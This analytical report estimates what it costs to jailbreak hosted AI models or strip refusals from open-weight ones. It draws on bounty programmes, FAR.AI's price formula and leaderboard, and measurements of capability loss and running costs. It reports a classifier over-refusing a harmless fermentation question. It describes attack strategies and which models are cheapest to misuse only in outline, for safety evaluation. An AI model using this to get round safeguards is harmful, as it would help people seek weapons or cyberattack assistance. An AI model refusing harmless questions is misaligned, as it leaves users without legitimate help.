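Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels that each had a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports in the post accompanying its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

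Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them against new attacks and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### The successor, 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested four generations of classifiers in later bounty programmes, again with eight questions. They recorded a *high-risk vulnerability* when an attack got answers to at least six of the eight questions, with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

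| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Reported time to find | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours, average for the 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that attack | 0.038% | 150 |
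| Two exchange classifiers, small then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours, average for the 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for that vulnerability | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The system in the last row guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. They needed 198,000 queries to find one high-risk vulnerability, compared with about 53,000 per vulnerability for the original design.

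With so few vulnerabilities, luck could account for part of the improvement. If the newest system were as weak as the original design, 198,000 queries would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the exchange classifier, they would turn up one or none almost half the time. The researchers also changed half of the questions and the rewards before testing the last two systems. There is reasonable evidence that exchange classifiers improved on the original design, but only weak evidence that the newest system is stronger than the two before it.

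Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a domain. The attack that took 30 hours got answers to six of the eight questions, so it was universal by that definition. The researchers report that nobody succeeded because they required answers to all eight.

An unclaimed top prize doesn't show that a system is secure either. No bounty tester got the two-stage system in the third row to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours this took.

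The gains for Anthropic are clearer. The newest system costs 3.5% as much to run as the original design. If that design added about as much to the cost of running the model as the 2025 classifiers did, the new one adds less than 1%. It refuses 0.05% of requests, including any that it was right to refuse. The paper compares this with 0.38% in 2025, but its own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The lower cost also matters for attackers, because a provider can afford to run cheap classifiers on all of its traffic.

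### What a bounty shows about the price

The bounties in Anthropic's later programmes rose to a maximum of between $25,000 and $35,000. It is tempting to treat such a sum as the price of a jailbreak, but a bounty is only an offer. Suppose a tester expects to spend h hours, values each hour at w dollars and has a probability q of winning a prize of B dollars. Taking part makes financial sense if

q × B > w × h.

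A tester who values their time at $100 an hour and spends 30 hours pursuing a $35,000 prize needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even. A claimed prize shows that at least one person was willing to hand over an attack for that amount, while an unclaimed one shows that nobody eligible and interested managed to win it.

The payments were small for the amount of work. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 for about 4,720 hours, or roughly $20 an hour, and the public demonstration paid about $15 an hour. Many people probably took part out of interest or to build a reputation. Specialists who can earn several times as much elsewhere may have spent little or no time on the work.

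Total hours overstate the time one expert would need, because many people working separately repeat one another's early steps. At $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours spent on the newest system are worth about $174,000, five times the largest prize. Successful testers reported spending between 27 and 100 hours on attacks that answered every question, but those times understate the effort because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. A capable attacker would probably need more time than the successful testers reported but less than the 1,736-hour total.

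Some features of a bounty make the attacker's task look easier than it is. Anthropic described its system to the 2025 testers and told them which of their answers had passed. In the later programmes, it gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria and let them send queries without using up credits. It also had no reason to ban them for attacking the model. A real attacker sending 198,000 queries would have to pay for them and would probably lose many accounts.

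Other features make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic chose the 2025 participants partly for their ethical judgement, which excludes the people it is most worried about. For someone who already has a working jailbreak, h is close to zero, and they could win a new prize in an afternoon. But they may keep the attack if using it or selling it to someone else is worth more to them than the prize. A prize can therefore go unclaimed while several people hold attacks that would win it.

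OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 had similar limits. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that it offered a first prize of $25,000 and was open only to applicants with experience in AI testing, security or biosecurity. It covered only the model in OpenAI's Codex desktop app and ran from late April to late July 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome, so we cannot yet use the prize to estimate the cost of a jailbreak.

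### Newer models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success on Astra and between two and three on Sol.

That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which lowers those models' scores. If OpenAI built the cyber tests the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. The system card also describes a harder test, in which adaptive attackers have several turns. Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget, and it did better than earlier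 models.

The system card's tests exclude the classifiers that OpenAI runs around the model, so they measure only one of the layers a real attacker would face. They also don't include a time comparable to AISI's seven hours. Anthropic does not appear to have published expert times or bounty results for Claude Opus 5.5.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool spends fewer hours but sends more queries, which the provider can count and trace to accounts. Davies expects attacks to keep growing more complex, because his team has built better attacks every time the developers have improved their safeguards.

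## How is a hosted jailbreak priced in dollars, and why do prices differ a hundredfold?

Expert hours are hard to compare between teams because they depend on who the expert is. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran one fixed set of attacks against hosted models from four companies and estimated what an attacker would spend on API calls to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $100 to $600 for two of the models in four of the five kinds of misuse tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the other two models.

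### The test

The four models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests were openly malicious. The other half asked for technical details without stating a purpose, and outside experts checked that these details had little legitimate use.

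The attacks combine 67 building blocks, such as ways of framing a request, encodings and follow-up messages, most of them adapted from public sources. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 from the building blocks that tend to work in practice. Each attack then went through up to three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

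1. The team tried the attack on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as universal.

The team also sent every request ten times without an attack. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none. Repeating a request therefore gets an attacker very little from any of the four models.

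### From attempts to dollars

The cost formula describes an attacker who works through a list of candidate attacks in random order and stops at the first one that proves universal. With simplified symbols, it is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × R.

- c is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the prompt and the answer and on the provider's API prices.
- The square brackets give the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. A share s of the candidates gets through, and the attacker tests those on 103 requests in total.
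- V ÷ W is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through before finding a universal one. V is the number of candidates on the list, and W is the number expected to pass both tests.
- R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful candidates have no distinguishing building blocks in common, and rises as they overlap.

The short test saves money because it removes most bad candidates and very few good ones. A candidate that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing, while one that works 20% of the time has about a 6% chance. The longer test needs 103 requests to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. Before calculating W, the team also marks down unreliable candidates, giving no credit to those that work half the time or less and treating those that work at least 90% of the time as fully reliable.

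Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs five cents, 10% of candidates pass the short test, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests, and R is 3. Each candidate takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the attacker goes through 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 candidates. The cost is

$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 3 = $131.25.

Without the correction for near-duplicates, the figure would be $43.75. R can reach 3 with little overlap, for example when there are twenty equally good candidates and each pair shares about a tenth of its building blocks.

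With this correction, the formula probably overstates the price for an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own list, because that attacker finds a first success just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble one another. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variants of one trick expose a model less than ten unrelated tricks do. That difference matters to a provider, which might stop all ten variants with a single fix.

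### Prices by model and domain

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

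"Over $14,200" means that none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for that model and domain. All the exact prices are below $1,200, which is what Anthropic estimated a practised team would need to spend on computing to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3.

An attacker who skips the short test and runs every candidate on 103 requests pays much more, at $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Running the short test first therefore saves more money than attacking Grok instead of Gemini.

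FAR.AI's publicity leads with two other figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each is the average spent per jailbreak, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. That implies totals of about $3,650 for Grok's 63 jailbreaks and $5,000 for Gemini's 18. The figures in the table instead estimate what an attacker would spend to find the first jailbreak in one particular domain.

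The two measures would agree in a simple random search. If one candidate in 50 works, the attacker tests 50 on average for each success, including the first. The measures differ here mainly because the formula discounts unreliable candidates and corrects for near-duplicates. The averages also count a jailbreak only once even if it works in several domains. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, while the formula gives $206.

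The launch post also says the $58 attack on Grok got harmful information in every domain, but the technical results don't support this. An attack counted towards the $58 if it was universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal for Grok in biology.

### What expertise is worth

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
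| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok, and 26 times as likely against Gemini. Finding one that works on Grok would take about 16 tries on average for someone choosing at random, and between one and two for the expert. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release, adds the two columns together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Many of these use the same building blocks, so the number of separate weaknesses is smaller.

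This expertise saves little in API fees. If a guided attack costs as much to test as a random one, expert guidance cuts the average spent per jailbreak from $58 to about $5 for Grok and from $278 to about $11 for Gemini. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the saving would pay for about half an hour of the expert's time on Grok and less than three hours on Gemini. An attacker who already has the toolkit can replace the expert with a few hundred dollars of API credit.

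The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, and they took fewer attempts, which gives the provider fewer chances to notice. But they revealed the same kind of weakness as random attacks. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the two kinds of attack were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.93). Against Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert did no better than chance.

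These results probably understate what an expert could do by concentrating on one model, because the tester had to spread the 500 attacks evenly over all 23 basic strategies and could not tailor them.

### Why one model costs more than another

The prices differ partly because the providers screen different subjects. Hosting cannot explain the difference, since all four models are hosted. When the team sent its requests without any attack, the providers' systems blocked some of them before the model answered. The rates below are averages over the two sets of requests.

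| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

All four providers block most plain requests about biological weapons, and biology is the only domain where no attack was universal against Gemini or Grok. Google and SpaceXAI evidently know how to screen requests, but they had not applied the same protection to explosives or hacking.

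The share of plain requests a provider blocks does not determine the price of a jailbreak, however. Grok's provider blocked 39% of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok. OpenAI's system blocked only 1% of the chemical requests in advance, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry. Its protection there must come mostly from the model's training or from later checks.

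FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to refine before use. He also considers biology easier to screen than chemistry. International conventions already list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive information is how to make them, and much of that is ordinary industrial chemistry. Screening is harder still in computer security, where malicious and legitimate programs can be very similar and coding tools bring in much of the developers' revenue.

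Developers also disagree about how urgent it is to fix jailbreaks. FAR.AI has reported universal jailbreaks that it considered severe. According to Gleave, one developer replied that fixing them was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority.

The difference between two versions of Grok suggests that a provider can raise the price in one domain fairly quickly. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. No version of Claude or GPT in the study was as weak as Grok 4.3, and the team found no universal jailbreaks for the older versions it tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

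The strictest screening also catches harmless questions. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. The study measured only how well each model resisted attack, so a provider could score well by refusing many harmless questions.

The 75% threshold can also turn a moderate difference in robustness into a very large difference in price. Suppose one attack works on 80% of requests to one model and 65% of requests to another. The attack has about an 89% chance of passing the 103-request test on the first model and less than a 2% chance on the second, ignoring the study's adjustment for unreliable candidates. A price for universal jailbreaks would therefore make the second model look dozens of times as safe, even though an attacker who needs only a few answers would notice little difference between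 them.

### Why $14,200 is a bound and not a price

If an attacker tries 1,000 random candidates and none works, a working one may still exist among the millions left untested. A rule of thumb called the *rule of three* says that after n failures and no successes, the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, fewer than about three candidates in 1,000 would work, so the average search would take at least about 333 candidates. The study uses this reasoning to set a minimum cost.

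A minimum of this kind applies only to attacks from the same collection. The 1,000 failures provide very little evidence about how an attacker would fare with a technique that isn't among the 67 building blocks. The real price could be below $14,200 or far above it.

The $14,200 figure is also hard to reproduce. The random search on Grok cost about $3,650, and its opening round alone took 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost no more than about nine cents. At that rate, testing 333 candidates on eight biology requests each would cost about $240. Each attempt would have to cost more than $5 for the total to reach $14,200.

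Timm and colleagues report the same cost in biology, over $14,200, for all four models, although the models' API prices differ. The figure also stays the same if the attacker skips the short test, even though skipping it should make the search about 13 times as expensive. This suggests that the team calculated one ceiling and applied it throughout, so it is safer to read "over $14,200" as meaning that they found no jailbreak.

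The claim that prices vary more than a hundredfold therefore depends on which prices are compared. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives 245, but this compares a minimum from one method with an average from another. Using only the prices from the formula, the ratio is between 69 and 139 for Grok and between 24 and 46 for Gemini. All of these ratios depend on the doubtful $14,200 figure.

The counts of successful attacks are better evidence of a large gap. By the rule of three, zero successes in 500 guided attacks means a success rate below about 0.6%. Grok's rate of 77% is at least 128 times as high, and Gemini's 46% is at least 77 times as high. The calculation is rough because one person chose the 500 attacks, so they are not a random sample. It still supports a roughly hundredfold difference in how often these particular attacks work, without relying on any dollar figure.

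Timm and colleagues write that the adaptive attacks they left out, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost substantially more than fixed attacks. They do not give a dollar figure.

The time an expert needs provides another check on the price. Gleave estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that jailbreaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 takes a determined expert weeks, compared with the roughly seven hours that Davies reported for a well-defended system in 2025. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, two weeks of work costs $8,000 and four weeks costs $16,000. These labour costs are close to the $14,200 in API fees only by coincidence.

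### How firm are the exact prices?

The prices for Grok and Gemini rest on real successes, but the dollar amounts depend on the choices in the formula. Timm and colleagues recalculated the median price over the five domains with different settings:

| Setting | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short test of 8 requests (the main estimate) | $164 | $393 |
| Short test of 3 requests | $122 | $285 |
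| Short test of 30 requests | $323 | $979 |
| No short test | $925 | $3,300 |

The price also rises roughly in proportion to the length of the longer test. The team varied that test from 21 to 441 requests, depending on how sure the attacker wants to be. A criminal who needs answers to a dozen questions has no reason to run a 441-request test. Grok remained the cheapest model and Gemini the second cheapest under every setting, so the price ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

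The formula's estimated price falls as the threshold for universality rises, even though an attacker should expect to pay more for a more reliable jailbreak. The longer test also shrinks, because it takes fewer requests to tell 90% from 100% than to tell 60% from 70%. By the study's method, it needs 142 requests at a 60% threshold and 25 at a 90% threshold. The price estimates are therefore a poor guide to how prices differ between more and less reliable jailbreaks.

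The grader's errors matter more in some domains than in others. The grader, a language model called GPT-5.4-mini, checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. Members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 89%. It counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of successful ones. Agreement was 86% before the team re-examined the answers on which the grader and the labellers differed. The team did not re-examine the answers on which they agreed, so the 89% is probably slightly too high.

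The grader missed a third of the attacks' successes in biology, which makes models look safer than they are. If it missed a third for every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. Gemini and Grok could therefore look stronger in biology partly because of the grader's errors. Those errors are unlikely to be the full explanation, since ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did pass the biology threshold and both companies block most plain biology requests.

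The grader probably does not explain the results for Claude and GPT. The labellers also read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreaks after the second check. Both models are older versions, but they did equally well.

Neither the grader nor the labellers checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so a $102 jailbreak may produce instructions that do not work. The labellers, who were not weapons experts, looked for specific, consistent instructions that an expert could assess.

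For most attackers, the largest cost missing from these prices is the toolkit. The prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's building blocks, the software that combines them, a set of test requests and an automated grader. According to the launch post, a person could find some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes of searching. Putting them into a working system takes longer. If that took an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, the toolkit would cost $4,000, or 39 times as much as the search for a chemical jailbreak of Grok. Timm and colleagues accept that, for an attacker without the tools, their figures show which models are harder to jailbreak but not what the attack would cost.

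### Other measures and newer models

The price of finding a jailbreak does not show how much the jailbreak is worth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale that tries to cover both how hard a jailbreak is to find and how much it is worth. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale gives a jailbreak zero to three points for each of four qualities: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

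FAR.AI's price corresponds mainly to the last of these. The forum considers the gain in capability the most important, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if it adds nothing to what other tools already provide. The scale is designed for cyberattacks. The forum is taking comments on the scale until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

FAR.AI's prices date from July 2026, and newer models have since replaced some of those it tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers several of the newer models. It reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks from public competitions.

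| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to get one harmful chemical answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 18 from Gemini 4 Neon. Assuming each attempt costs ten cents, one answer would cost about $7.10 from Astra and $1.80 from Neon. These prices are for one answer, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices for a jailbreak that works on most of a domain.

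On this measure, the gap between OpenAI and Google is only about fourfold in chemistry and twofold in biology. Google may have improved its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, but much of the narrowing could come from the difference in method, because this measure has no 75% threshold to widen the gap. All three models' safeguards are also slightly weaker in biology than in chemistry. FAR.AI found the reverse for Gemini, though the two organisations use different requests and attacks.

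People attacking models directly also find large differences. In a 24-model contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most robust model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least robust, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attacker would therefore need 38 times as many attempts for one success against GPT-6.1 Terra as against Nemotron.

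## What else does each attacker pay, and which model is cheapest to misuse?

A working jailbreak or an altered copy of a model is only the first item on an attacker's bill. The attacker may have to pay the fixed cost again after each fix, and pays the marginal cost with every use. If B is the fixed cost of building an attack, k the number of times the attacker has to build it, m the marginal cost and n the number of uses, the total is

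B × k + m × n.

### Six months of building attacks

If the provider of a hosted model fixes the current jailbreak once a month, an attacker who wants harmful help for six months needs six jailbreaks. An attacker with open weights only has to remove the refusals once, because the developer can't patch a private copy.

The prices below come from the earlier sections. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of a universal jailbreak at $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Vonk reports Anthropic's estimate that a practised team would spend $1,200 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals.

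| Model | One build | Builds | Total for building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hosted model | $278 | 6 | $1,668 |
| Strong hosted model | At least $14,200 | 6 | At least $85,200 |
| Open-weight model | $1,200 | 1 | $1,200 |

The order of the two cheaper options depends on the assumption that the provider fixes the jailbreak every month. The weak hosted model is cheaper than the open-weight model if the provider makes no more than three fixes in six months, because four jailbreaks cost $1,112 and five cost $1,390. If the provider makes no fixes, the attacker pays $278, less than a quarter of the open-weight price.

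The turning point depends on the prices used. At the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3, the hosted model is cheaper for up to 15 jailbreaks. For cyberattacks, the FAR.AI team's formula gives $581 for Gemini, which makes the hosted model cheaper for only two jailbreaks. If somebody has already published a good altered copy, the open-weight model costs nothing to build and the hosted model can't be cheaper. The strong hosted model is the most expensive to misuse in every case, even if the doubtful $14,200 figure is ten times too high.

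The table also uses the cost of the first jailbreak for every replacement, but a replacement could cost less or more. An attacker who keeps searching after the first success may have several spares, and would pay nothing more if a fix blocked only one of them. But a fix that blocks a whole class of attacks makes the remaining ones harder to find. If each monthly fix removed half of the attacks that still worked, the price of a jailbreak would double each time, and six jailbreaks of the weak model would cost about $17,500.

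A ban is usually easier for an attacker to get over than a fix to the jailbreak, because after a ban the jailbreak still works and the attacker only needs another account. With open weights, the recurring work comes from new releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, and an attacker who wanted each new model would have to remove the refusals again or wait for someone else to do it. But upgrading is optional, because the old copy keeps working.

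### The cost of running the model

AISI published running costs when it compared open-weight and hosted models on cyber tasks. In the longest test, a model tried to break into a simulated corporate network and could use up to 100 million tokens per run. Tokens are fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. AISI also compared costs on individual tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

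| Hosted model | Open-weight model | Run of 100 million tokens | One task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $85 against $46 | $15.17 against $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 against $1.19 | $12.50 against $0.28 |

These estimates use the API prices that each model's developer advertises and do not cover rented hardware. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies' services and warns that real computing costs may vary.

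A developer's API serves the model with its refusals in place, so an attacker who has altered the weights has to run the altered copy somewhere else. Running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. The model has about 744 gigabytes of weights and needs a machine with roughly eight data-centre GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the machine costs $16 an hour, or about $70,000 for six months of continuous use.

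Most attackers would rent the machine only when they needed it. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combine two known flaws into a working attack on the Chrome browser. This took eight hours and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. Renting an eight-GPU machine for the same time would cost $128. Flash may need fewer GPUs, but much of the difference arises because an API provider can serve many customers from one machine at once.

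The test also took 20 minutes of a person's attention. At $100 an hour, that is about $33, more than it cost to run the model.

The table shows how running costs change the comparison for an attacker who wants 100 runs like AISI's over the six months. It uses AISI's $85 figure for both hosted models, although AISI measured it only on Anthropic's. The table also assumes a run on a private machine takes eight hours, as the Chrome test did.

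| Route | Building | 100 runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, unaltered, through an API | $0 | $4,600 | $4,600 |
| Open-weight model, altered, three runs at a time on a rented machine | $1,200 | $4,267 | $5,467 |
| Weak hosted model | $1,668 | $8,500 | $10,168 |
| Open-weight model, altered, one run at a time on a rented machine | $1,200 | $12,800 | $14,000 |
| Strong hosted model | At least $85,200 | $8,500 | At least $93,700 |

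Building makes up only about a sixth of the weak hosted model's total cost. How the attacker uses the rented machine matters more than the price of removing the refusals. If the attacker does one run at a time, the altered model costs less than the weak hosted model for up to ten runs and more beyond that.

The first row has no building cost because some open-weight models help with attacks without modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses many openly malicious requests, so the attacker has to leave out the malicious purpose. The company that runs the API could also notice the attacker, but the attacker can choose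 among several companies or run the model privately.

Running costs matter much less to an attacker who only wants answers to questions. A thousand questions at ten cents each cost $100, so which model is cheapest depends on the cost of building the attack.

### How much ability an attack destroys

An attacker also pays for answers that the attack has made worse. If an attack reduces the share of correct answers by a fraction d, the cost of each correct answer rises to

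m ÷ (1 − d).

A 50% loss doubles the price, and a 90% loss multiplies it by ten. The formula assumes the attacker can recognise a correct answer. That is realistic for a program that either breaks into a test machine or fails, but much less so for a laboratory procedure.

Early measurements suggested that this loss could be a serious obstacle. Nikolić and colleagues named it the "jailbreak tax" in 2025, after testing eight kinds of attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with mathematics and biology questions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss in those tests ranged from almost nothing for fine-tuning to more than 90% for attacks in which another language model rewords the request.

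Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic then measured the loss on stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including participants in Anthropic's bounty programmes. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

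| Model and attack | Average loss of accuracy | Cost of a correct answer, if the unattacked model = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all jailbreaks | 33.1% | 149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, all jailbreaks | 7.7% | 108 |
| The same Opus 4.6, strongest automated attack | About 2% | 102 |

The smaller model lost more, partly because it could not decode heavily disguised questions that the larger ones could. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least.

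Most of these jailbreaks traded quality for stealth. Some elaborate disguises got past Anthropic's classifiers more than half the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The strongest automated attack, however, got past them in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on capability loss as a safeguard. Anthropic sells these models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how useful they remain to an attacker.

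Multiple-choice questions are easier than real projects, however. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, some jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. If a jailbroken hosted model lost that much in the 100-run example, the attacker would need about 167 runs for the same results. The weak hosted model's total would rise from $10,168 to about $15,800, more than the altered open-weight model costs on a private machine. The study covered only Claude models and used harmless questions, so the loss could differ for other models and harmful requests.

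Removing the refusals from an open-weight model seems to reduce its capability only slightly. The Japanese technology article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (ITmedia) reports that the version of GLM-5.3 altered by Anthropic lost only a few percent on some of the cyber tests. A loss of 3% raises the cost of a useful result by about 3%.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A cheap model is of little use to an attacker if it can't do the job. AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones on cyber tasks by finding the earlier hosted model whose results each one matched. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI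 had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests. It also says its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since the team did not tune its tools to them. A low price per run can mislead, because more runs don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. An attacker could buy 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus, but in the network attack DeepSeek fell behind even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the most capable hosted models.

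*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the next open-weight model's results on the same network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best hosted models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended company, at least if it already has access to the network.

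Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it never gained full control of the program. The most capable models gained full control with 20 of the 41 on average. The testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results from them.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results from tests by Irregular, a security company. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of the long attack scenarios in one of Irregular's test sets. Hosted models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now solved some too. But Irregular finds that the best hosted models are still clearly better at continuing a long operation after something fails.

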